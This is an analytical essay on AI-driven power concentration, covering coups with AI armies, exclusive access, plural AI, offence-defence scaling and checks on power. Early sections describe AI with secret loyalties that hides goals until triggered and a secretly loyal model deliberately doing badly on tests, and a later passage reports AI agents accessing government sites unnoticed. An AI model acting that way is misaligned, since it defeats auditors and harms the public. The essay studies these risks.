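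**Secret loyalties.** An AI might appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most that executives at AI companies would create such a loyalty, though an official, an employee or a foreign government might also do so. If AI systems design their own successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach the systems an army uses. Researchers have already built AI models that conceal a goal until a certain condition is met. In 2025 this kind of deception was crude and easy to discover, and building it into a major company's model without colleagues noticing would have been very difficult.

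**Exclusive access.** A few people might have AI that could enable a coup and that nobody else can match. This could happen if one project gets far ahead of the others or if access narrows within a project. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI took over the work of AI researchers, senior executives or officials might be the only people with access to the best systems, and they might be able to hide how good those systems were.

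Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to shrink, because the cost of developing a frontier model rises 2.5-fold a year and because governments might merge projects for security. They also list reasons to expect the opposite. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year, so followers can copy the leaders with much less compute. More than twenty groups trained models near the frontier between 2020 and early 2025, compared with four in the two decades before. Davidson and colleagues consider these reasons weaker, but models released since then lend them some support, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still close together.

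### Which of these needs a lead

A leader could gain a personally loyal AI army without any company being ahead of the others. For example, a country could buy robot soldiers from five equally good companies, each with a fifth of the market, and have all five train the robots to obey the president. The president would then command the whole force. This could happen even if the country had only 1% of the world's AI and its robots were a generation behind the best, because they would only need to be good enough to replace soldiers who would have refused an illegal order.

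| Condition | What makes a coup easier | Whether it needs a lead over rival developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Nobody in the chain of command can refuse | No |
| Secret loyalties | Auditors cannot tell whom the AI serves | No, but a lead makes detection harder |
| Exclusive access | One group's AI is much better than its opponents' | Usually, because rivals could otherwise arm the opponents |

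To stay hidden, a secret loyalty in an AI model requires an advantage over the people looking for it. A company far ahead of its rivals would have this advantage, since no outside auditor would have AI good enough to examine its models. If a rival's AI were just as good, the auditor could use that. Davidson and colleagues also note that an audit might fail because the company doesn't let auditors see enough of the model or its training data. A company could restrict access in this way even if it were in fifth place.

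Exclusive access requires a gap by definition, but the important gap is between the group and whoever would resist it. If two companies had equally good AI and the army had nothing comparable, each company could threaten the state, as Birch and Cedar could in the previous section. But its rival could sell or lend AI to the army, so a group's exclusive access is secure only if the group is ahead of every developer that would help its opponents.

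Progress in AI research could make the most difference at this point. The report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months of AI research becoming fully automated. If that happened, a company with a four-month lead would be as far ahead of its rival as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from about three years earlier.

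The conditions also reinforce one another. Exclusive access would make either kind of loyalty easier to arrange, and an AI that was secretly loyal to one person could do better work for that person than for everyone else. A government that took its strategic advice from such an AI would get little help from a competitor's equally good product. According to the report, the danger would be serious even with several leading projects, but significantly greater with only one, because nobody else could audit it properly and the government would have no other supplier.

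A weaker form of exclusive access already exists. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that the company first gave it to selected organisations, through a programme called Glasswing, to help them strengthen their defences. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* (2026) regards this as a useful precedent, but points out that it lets a few private individuals decide who gets a capability that may be comparable to a state's. The essay also suggests that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption, though disruption falls far short of taking over a country. Anthropic used its control to help defenders, but a company with other aims could have chosen different recipients.

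### Two kinds of safeguard

The report recommends both a relative and an absolute limit, although it does not describe them that way. The relative limit is that governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers, which limits each supplier's share. The absolute limit is that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Dividing an army's AI purchases among several companies does not guarantee protection against a coup. If an army buys a third of its AI from each of three companies, and one company's systems are secretly loyal to its chief executive, that executive controls a third of the force. That could be enough to seize power, because a plotter doesn't have to defeat an entire army if most of it stays out of the fight. In the example of the five companies, dividing the purchases made no difference, because all five had trained their robots to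 obey the same president.

Having several suppliers still makes a coup harder if their AI systems would resist one another. This requires that the systems follow the law rather than whoever gives the orders, and that one company's systems be able to stop another's. To verify this, a regulator would have to test how the AI responds to an illegal order, as well as count the contracts.

A share threshold could also measure control instead of ownership, as the fraction of a country's military AI that obeys one person. It would identify the president in the example, whose share is 100%. This fraction is a much better relative measure of the danger to that country than a share of the world's compute. But elected heads of state already command 100% of their armed forces in most democracies, and the ability of human soldiers to disobey protects everyone else.

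### How few soldiers it can take

Coup plotters have seized power with very small forces. In May 1961, fewer than 4,000 South Korean soldiers, less than 1% of an army of about 600,000, took over the government in Seoul. The rest of the army did not fight them, partly because the country's president refused to order loyal units to put down the coup.

Davidson and colleagues write that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. 80,000 Hours adds that the plotters had no technological advantage and did this by persuading the other forces to stand aside. The size of the whole army hardly matters if almost none of it resists. Under the formula a/(a + d) from the earlier sections, an attacking force of 4,000 has a less than 1% chance of success if 596,000 equally good soldiers resist, a 50% chance if 4,000 do, and a 91% chance if 400 do.

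A list of successful coups makes them look easier than they are, because it leaves out failed attempts. Coups are also extremely rare in mature democracies, where soldiers tend to stay loyal to the constitution and expect others to do the same. The historical record therefore shows only that a small share of a country's armed force can be enough to seize power under the right conditions, and it provides little evidence about how often those conditions occur.

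AI could make coups easier or harder. Plotters would no longer need to recruit soldiers, who might refuse or inform the authorities. But past plotters also benefited from the hesitation of officers outside the plot, who waited to see which side was winning. AI systems that were reliably trained to defend the constitution might respond within minutes. If such systems made up most of an army, a few battalions could be less likely to succeed than they were in 1961.

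### From one country to the whole world

A coup in a country with little AI would be a disaster for the people who live there, but it would not give the plotters control of anyone else. Davidson and colleagues think that after a coup in the country with the most advanced AI, the new rulers could eventually gain control of the rest of the world by developing new weapons, growing their economy faster or preventing other countries from developing powerful AI. So a country's share and lead may have almost no effect on whether a coup succeeds there, but a large effect on how far the consequences spread.

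Estimates of the global danger have to combine these steps. For example, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post that first appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people who control it intend.

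The 23% is conditional on these assumptions. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that alignment would be solved if it came, would put the overall chance of this outcome at about 7%. The lower figure would not mean a safer future, since AI that nobody controls is also dangerous.

More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total if the routes do not overlap. This figure is lower, according to nonplus, mainly because officials in the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

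These routes differ in how much they depend on share and on lead. An autocrat already controls his own state but may still need his country to have a lead over the democracies. The head of a democratic government has an army and legal authority but lacks the AI, which a company could supply. Together, the two might be able to act with a smaller lead than either would need alone. A company's leader who acts without the government has no army or legal authority, and so would need AI good enough to overcome both the state and any rival that came to the state's aid.

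nonplus acknowledges that the figures are judgements. They have wide ranges and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep someone's opinions consistent with one another, but it cannot make them accurate. The order of the routes is therefore more useful than the exact percentages, though it too could change if the reason for the low company figure turned out to be wrong.

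### Whether a government would stop a company

Cotra doubts that reason. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find flaws before hackers do, and auditors may soon need it to detect fraud. If one company were far ahead, a government could protect itself from that company only by using the company's own product.

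Davidson and colleagues mention, but leave out of their main analysis, a scenario in which a company outgrows its own country rather than the whole world. It could buy its way to becoming the de facto government without ever breaking a law or using force. Competition authorities might object before then, but only if they were still able to enforce a ruling.

Cotra and nonplus are mostly describing different moments, so they disagree less than it seems. Today a government can arrest a company's executives, cut off its electricity or occupy its data centres. Once the army depends on the company's AI, some of those options may no longer work. nonplus's reasoning holds if the government acts before then, but Cotra fears that an intelligence explosion could leave very little time to do so.

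To stop a dangerous company in time, a government has to notice the danger, still have the means to act, and decide to use them. If each has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the government stops the company 73% of the time. At 80% each, it succeeds only 51% of the time, so a government can be an unreliable safeguard even when it is very likely to succeed at each step.

Noticing these cases may be the hardest part. When Davidson and colleagues wrote their report, no law required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. They also warn that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell the models they use internally and to train those models to obey the law, but both remedies need a third party to check that companies comply.

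Recent American policy gives little reason to be confident that the government would decide to act. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the country's financial regulator in the middle of the year, which the company failed to notice at the time. These events show that the government chose not to regulate. It could still change its mind if a company became an obvious threat, but it would then have to build its means of oversight in a hurry.

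Governments have also been willing to confront AI companies. Stead and Hobbs describe the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over military uses of the company's AI as a "warning shot" for how the risks of concentrated power will appear. The warning applies to both sides, because a private company tried to limit what an elected government's army could do, and the government wanted powerful AI with fewer limits on its use.

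Instead of stopping a threatening company, a government could take it over, as one of Cotra's readers expects, or the government's leader could ally with it. Either would remove the danger of the company acting alone, but would put the best AI and the army under the same command. Such an alliance is one of nonplus's two largest routes to extreme concentration. The strength that makes the government a good safeguard against companies therefore also makes its leader dangerous.

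## A world in which everyone holds powerful AI

If a company and the government that restrains it can both become dangerous, one alternative is to make sure nobody has much more AI than anyone else. Suppose a thousand actors, including governments, companies, universities and a few criminal groups, each hold 0.1% of the world's AI. Suppose also that AI has become so capable that each of them can do what only states can do now, such as shut down another country's power grid or develop a biological weapon.

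Under a share threshold, none of the thousand counts as dangerous, whether the line is 30% or 1%, and nobody has a lead. All of them count as dangerous under an absolute threshold such as "able to shut down a national power grid".

The share threshold gives the right answer about domination. If an attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d), as in earlier sections, one of 1,000 equal actors has a 0.1% chance against the other 999 together. Against a single victim, its chance is 50% if nobody helps the victim and 9% if nine others do. Equality therefore protects people mainly when bystanders help them.

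The absolute threshold gives the right answer about harm, but the amount of harm depends on how many actors would attack. If a thousand actors each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tries that year is 63%. A single holder with the same yearly chance would try about once in a thousand years, though nobody could stop it.

As with armies, the result depends on which opponent the threshold is defined against. If the engineers who run a future grid have powerful AI too, most of the thousand may fall below the threshold without becoming any less capable.

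### The case for spreading AI

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues for "plural AI", meaning broad access to many different models. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He thinks broad access is the best way to help people secure their own websites and systems. He also thinks several companies competing with closed models are much safer than one company, and that freely downloadable open-weight models reduce the risk of monopoly further.

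Naam would like developers to use their AI to check one another's AI. This would help auditors find the secret loyalties described in the previous section.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam contrasts the plural world with a "singleton" world, in which safety depends on trustworthy people building one extremely powerful AI and getting it right. He puts the burden of proof on those who prefer the singleton. He argues that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, whereas excessive concentration of power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He expects accidents and malicious use in a plural world, but notes that the printing press, the internet and mobile phones caused harm too but improved life overall.

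The historical argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on technologies with limited worst cases. Nobody could kill a million people by misusing a printing press, for example. The record of such technologies is little evidence about one whose worst case is much larger. One of Naam's readers made a similar point by asking him to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

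Naam accepts a version of this objection, saying he would reconsider if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Some experts are close to believing that. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, who sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Overthrowing a government falls short of extinction, but someone who accepted that estimate would have trouble dismissing the risk of extinction as hypothetical. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, but he doesn't propose a singleton.

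### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument against spreading dangerous capabilities. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If physics had allowed people to make a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, governments could not have kept the method secret or removed the materials from circulation. Enough people would have used such bombs to destroy many cities.

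The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
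- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

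| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction is so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Very many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Much worse global warming |
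| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Type 1 is the main threat in the world of a thousand equal holders. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. At a rate of one in a million, the chance that at least one person would want to devastate civilisation is about 0.1% if a thousand people have the means, and 63% if a million do. A thousand organisations that each gave a thousand employees unsupervised access would create that million. For this danger, the number of people with unsupervised access therefore matters more than the number of organisations or their shares.

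Making people less violent would help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of potential destroyers might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and he treats these outcomes as about equally likely. Halving the number of destroyers therefore prevents devastation only if the full number would have been enough to cause it and the remaining half are too few.

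He therefore concentrates on policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He does not recommend building it, and says little about its dangers because he considers them well known. Naam's objection that the proposed remedies for misuse are a risk factor for totalitarianism applies here, because whoever ran such a system would have a nearly complete view of any opposition.

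### Whether a monopoly would be safer

Having a single holder of powerful AI would seem to solve the problem of proliferation. 80,000 Hours lists three possible benefits: a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety, great-power war would no longer be a risk if one country held all the power, and terrorists would be much less likely to get dangerous capabilities. But it argues that regulation, international coordination and technical safety work might reduce these risks without a monopoly. Some measures help with both proliferation and concentrated power, including audits for hidden goals and, with good enough safeguards, wider access to AI for defence.

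The best reply is that the race to gain a monopoly would be dangerous. A company or country that expected the winner to control everything would have a strong reason to take risks, and so would its rivals. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticises a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which safety-minded companies develop powerful AI as fast as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful companies overtake them. He argues that this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic plans to win the race, because each group considers itself the good side and speeds up. If several groups reason this way, the benefits of monopoly arrive only after the most dangerous part of the race.

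A monopoly would also leave Type 0 accidents possible. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released energy equal to 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the expected 6 million, because American scientists had misunderstood the role of one isotope. A monopolist could take its time over such calculations, which a competitor often can't, but nobody outside would have AI good enough to check its work.

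The Center for Humane Technology, on its podcast, says it would be bad to end up either with a handful of states and companies holding unprecedented power or with everyone holding it, and that the growing chaos in the second case would make people more likely to accept the first. If that is right, spreading AI carelessly could lead to concentrated power, because frightened voters might welcome a government that promised to take dangerous AI away from everyone else.

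Bostrom's more limited proposals would restrict specific activities, whereas much of this dispute treats AI as a single thing that people either share or withhold. To reduce the risk of engineered diseases, for example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. A government could restrict that one step while a thousand developers kept competing in everything else.

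### Why the balance depends on scale

Whether a thousand equal holders of powerful AI make one another safer depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attack or protection easier and cheaper. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies how this balance changes when both sides invest more. It treats the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. One such function, A/(A + D), gives 50% whenever the two sides invest equally, however much they invest, but in many real conflicts the attacker's chances at equal investment depend on how much both sides invest.

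One of their examples is the search for unknown flaws in software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the two sides make enough effort to find A and D of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N.

If the program has 100 flaws and the two sides are equally good at finding them, the results are as follows.

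| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides get better tools for finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, because fewer flaws are left for the attacker to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and find it in ground invasions too. A small army leaves gaps in a long border, but a large one can defend all of it, and attackers traditionally need about three times the defender's strength at the point where they break through.

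The pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold: a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually defend every point, gaps exist before then, and the attacker succeeds overall if and only if it gets through somewhere. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of interceptors hit, then on average one missile gets through when there are 10 of each, and 100 get through when there are 1,000 of each. Equal growth on both sides always helps the attacker here, because a ship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptors.

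The software model treats everyone who wants to fix flaws as a single defender, which is a large assumption when a thousand actors hold AI. Suppose 95 defenders and five attackers search software with 1,000 flaws. Each finds a random 2% of the flaws, or 10% with better AI.

| Flaws each actor finds | Flaws open to the attackers if defenders share all their discoveries | Flaws open if each defender fixes only those it finds itself |
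|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 94 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 369 |

Better AI almost eliminates the danger when defenders share what they find, and almost quadruples it when they don't. Naam's claim that many defenders can check any attacker therefore holds when defenders cooperate, but equal shares of AI do not guarantee that they will. The calculation assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search.

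Biology is a harder case, and Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example in which having better AI than the attacker may not be enough: even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The paper argues that the balance between offense and defense matters most when AI approaches a performance ceiling, where followers eventually catch up and defenders can no longer rely on having better AI.

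Defence against disease is also slow for physical reasons. An outbreak that began with one person and doubled every three days would reach a billion people in 90 days if nothing slowed it. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and people would have to receive them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that suggests attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is limited evidence, but if it is right, a world where everyone has equally powerful AI could be very vulnerable to engineered diseases even if it were fairly safe from hackers.

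### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Attackers and defenders both had much better AI in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, so the period offers an early test. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws.

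Three weeks later the NCSC did report "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined software designed to test an organisation's defences with cheap open models or access to closed ones from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

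This evidence supports Naam in one respect. Defenders used AI to repair software on a scale that a few human experts could not have matched, and the attackers relied on old weaknesses. But a repair protects only the organisations that install it, so a hospital that never updates its computers remains in the right-hand column of the table above. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) had already pointed out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only if companies invest in defence.

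An absolute threshold for each actor would probably have missed the rise, because no attacker could do anything new. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase hostile actors' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. A thousand ordinary attacks can do more damage than one extraordinary attack, even if none of the attackers could threaten a state. Individual attackers may soon become more capable, however. On 1 December the agency warned in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation.

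How quickly dangerous abilities reach everyone depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI found a gap of six or seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, by October or November 2026 anyone could download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April.

That lag gives defenders a head start. An organisation that installs patches within three months can fix the flaws closed models find before open models can find them, while one that takes a year is exposed for about half the year. Illegal resale shortens the head start, because criminals who can rent a closed model don't need to wait for an open one.

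People who fear domination by one company should want this lag to be short, but people who fear misuse should want it to be long. Half a year might be a reasonable compromise for software, where many defenders can respond in time, but it is very little time to prepare for a new disease.

### Retaliation and parity

Nuclear deterrence, which some people hope equal holders of AI would reproduce, depends on whether a country could still retaliate after a surprise attack, not on equal numbers of weapons. Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads in silos and an attack would destroy 99% of them. Another has 100 on submarines and would lose half. The first could retaliate with 10 warheads and the second with 50, although the first began with ten times as many.

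Bostrom writes that nuclear strategists widely believe the Cold War rivalry became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had weapons that could reliably survive a first strike, particularly on submarines. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards attacking first in a crisis. Building more silos was a less reliable solution, because an arsenal large enough to survive an attack could also threaten the other side's weapons. He argues that if some technology had made submarines easy to track, mutual fear could have led either country to attack first.

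AI could provide that technology. It might also let an attacker disable a rival's communications before the rival could order retaliation. A country could therefore have as much AI as its neighbour and still feel safe only if it struck first, and comparing their shares of AI would not reveal this danger.

Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked. A missile usually has an obvious origin, but a hacker can work through other people's computers, and investigators may never discover who released a virus. As Bostrom points out, even knowing they would be identified would not deter people who don't mind dying. The Cold War involved two governments that wanted to survive, so it is a poor guide to a world where small groups can do as much damage as those governments could.

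The number of relationships also grows quickly. The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, while a thousand actors would form 499,500. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a breakdown in deterrence each year, the annual chance of at least one breakdown would be 0.004% among nine actors and 39% among a thousand. Real relationships are not independent, and most pairs among the thousand would have no quarrel. But deterrence that is reliable enough for each pair can still be unreliable for the whole group.

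In the two-state model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, an intermediate offensive advantage is worst, because states must buy many weapons to deter attacks and any wars are large. A strong defensive advantage is best, because attacks are difficult and peace needs few weapons. With a very strong offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. This last result is hard to apply to engineered diseases, because a pandemic can keep spreading after its maker has stopped fighting. The model does suggest that a small shift from defence towards offence could make actors with equally powerful AI much worse off.

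### When institutions no longer need people

Most people could lose power even if none of the thousand actors attacked another. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this danger "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. It can happen without a leader, a coup or anyone deciding to take power.

Leaders depend on people who can refuse orders or resign. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, treats this as an implicit check on power, and asks whether explicit checks, such as constitutions, courts and elections, will be enough once AI does the work. A strike by workers who do 60% of a company's work stops more than half of it, but managers may hardly notice a strike if workers do only 1%. According to 80,000 Hours, uprisings would likewise lose their force once armies were automated.

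Competition between equals could speed this up. A company that replaced its workers with AI would have lower costs, and its competitors would have to follow or lose customers. This resembles Bostrom's Type 2b, in which many actors each gain from actions that together harm everyone. However, a loss of political influence does not meet his definition of devastation. He guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half the world's population into such an act. Automation could save many companies far more than that.

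A defender of plural AI can reply that "everyone" should mean every person, and that people who had their own AI would gain new leverage as their labour lost its value. They would have that leverage if they owned the AI that does the world's work and could switch it off. A subscription gives them much less leverage, since the provider can cut them off and loses only a little revenue if one of them cancels. Splitting the world's AI equally among a thousand companies gives no leverage to people who own none of those companies.

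AI might also strengthen the explicit checks. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could make direct democracy easier by combining the preferences of large numbers of people, and make institutions more transparent. That would be enough only if officials still had to obey a vote when nobody could strike, resign or rebel. Neither relative nor absolute thresholds would give warning, because both are used to assess one actor at a time, and in this case no single actor overrides anyone.

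### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Equal shares may not stay equal. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of world output. He assumes, as in his argument about countries, that a larger economy grows faster. Fifty-one of the people could then form a trading bloc, exclude the other 49 and eventually outgrow them completely. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25.

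If a bare majority broke away each time, the group would shrink from 26 to 14, then 8, 5, 3 and 2. After seven rounds, two people would control almost everything, although everyone started with 1%. The process would stop there because neither would have a majority.

Davidson presents this as an objection to the idea that a majority would outgrow the rest. People who foresaw the later rounds might refuse to begin, since anyone who joined the 51 could be among the next 25 to lose. But this foresight would not necessarily protect all 100. Suppose nobody will join a breakaway group that might later exclude them. Two people are safe together, but in a group of three, two can leave the third behind. Four are safe because a majority would need at least three members, and nobody wants to be in a group of three. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe, so 64 of the 100 could leave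 the other 36 behind without fearing a second split. The exact numbers depend on perfectly equal shares, but the example shows that cautious people could still exclude a large minority.

Davidson suggests that the fear of later splits might not stop the first one. He finds a shared ideology or a strong government the most convincing safeguards against them. The members might also accept the risk, as the organisers of coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split again.

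A binding promise among all 100 people would stop anyone from breaking away, but one among only 51 would let them exclude the other 49 without worrying that they would later turn on each other. A 50% threshold that treated coalitions as actors would apply to the 51 only after they had joined together, and their agreement might then look like an ordinary trade deal.

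## Whether others can still resist: a test that uses both measures

The 51 people in such a deal become a danger to the other 49 once the 49 can no longer take the deal to court, vote it down or tempt a few members away. Until then, the 51% share is only a warning. This suggests a third way to set a danger threshold, based on contestability. An actor crosses this threshold when other people and institutions can no longer resist, correct or remove the actor.

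Resisting a company, correcting it and removing its managers are different abilities. A newspaper resists a company by refusing its demand, a court corrects it by ordering it to pay damages, and a government removes its managers by appointing new ones. A company might lose in court every month and still have managers the government can't remove, because the government couldn't function without the company's AI.

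### Stead and Hobbs's three conditions

Contestability comes from the last part of Stead and Hobbs's three-part definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, they use it to do so, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This is a demanding standard because Stead and Hobbs describe the risk as global. Even a dictator who took over India, the most populous country, would rule less than a fifth of the world's people, well short of a majority.

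Share and lead matter most in the first part. Stead and Hobbs cite the market shares of Nvidia and TSMC as evidence of unequal access to hardware. Access to the best models can become unequal gradually, as one developer builds up a lead, or rapidly, through an intelligence explosion. It can also become unequal instantly if someone hacks another actor's AI or seizes it by force, and figures for each actor's share may then be out of date within a day. An actor can also gain an advantage by combining AI with other resources. For example, a government with a large secret police may get more power from ordinary AI than a company gets from the best model.

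The word "enough" makes absolute capability relevant, because the power needed to disempower a majority depends on what people and institutions can withstand. Stead and Hobbs list political, economic, military and informational ways to disempower a majority. One military way is to gain a decisive strategic advantage that neutralises other countries' defences and deterrents.

Entrenchment involves both relative share and absolute capability. Today leaders lose power when generals or senior officials turn on them, when workers strike, when a rival overtakes them, or when they die and their successors want something else. A self-reinforcing lead would stop rivals from overtaking, while automating the army and the civil service would remove the people who could refuse orders, whatever the leader's share of the world's AI. AI systems could also keep the values a leader chose for them after that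 leader dies.

This is a sensible definition of the catastrophe, but it would make a poor danger threshold, because by the time an actor met all three conditions, nobody could reverse the situation. A test of present contestability is less demanding because it requires only that others be unable to stop the actor now, even if they might recover the ability in ten years.

### Checks that depend on one another

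Hadshar gives a more detailed account of what others would be losing. Her notes in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* grew out of an exchange with the AI researcher Nora Ammann, who considers the undermining of existing checks and balances the most important general cause of concentrated power. Hadshar develops the idea in her own way and describes three kinds of check:

- Formal checks include laws and elections.
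- Material checks exist because many different people have money, military force or the ability to earn a living, and some of them are strong enough to oppose an actor.
- Informational checks exist because people can find out what is going on, and because the truth is often more convincing than lies.

Material checks depend mostly on relative share, because they rely on wealth and force being widely spread. Formal checks depend more on absolute capability, because they fail when an actor can defeat a particular institution. Hadshar emphasises that the loss of one check makes the others easier to undermine. A court can't rule against conduct it never learns about, and a ruling has little effect if the police depend on the company that lost the case.

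Hadshar's readers disagreed about whether formal checks could survive without material ones. One argued that democracy exists mainly because rulers need people to work and fight, so it would not outlast that need. Another pointed to Norway, which stayed democratic after it grew rich from oil. The second reader admitted that Norway is a single case, and that oil provides much less than 95% of its income. Norway also still needs workers and soldiers, so it is weak evidence about a country that needs neither.

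Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, identifies another reason why checks can fail together. Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can still question its governor and replace its leadership. Both checks work only if legislators can judge how well the bank is doing. Rost's main case is a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. Its overseers could not follow its reasoning, assess its answers or tell when to replace it. The same problem could arise with a company whose AI was far better than its regulators' AI.

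If three independent checks each have an 80% chance of stopping an actor, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three depend on a single ability that the overseers have an 80% chance of possessing, the chance is 20%. A country could therefore keep all its institutions and still become 25 times as likely to have no working check.

### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends the view, which goes back to the Roman republic, that freedom is the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain of the other's choices. They don't have to actually interfere, so a slave is dominated even if a kindly master never gives an order. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit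 (2024) compares a free choice to a set of open doors with no doorkeeper who could close one.

People have long applied the same reasoning to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* cites Joseph Priestley, who considered the American colonies to be in servitude even though they were lightly governed, because a power that could take one penny from the colonists could also take their last.

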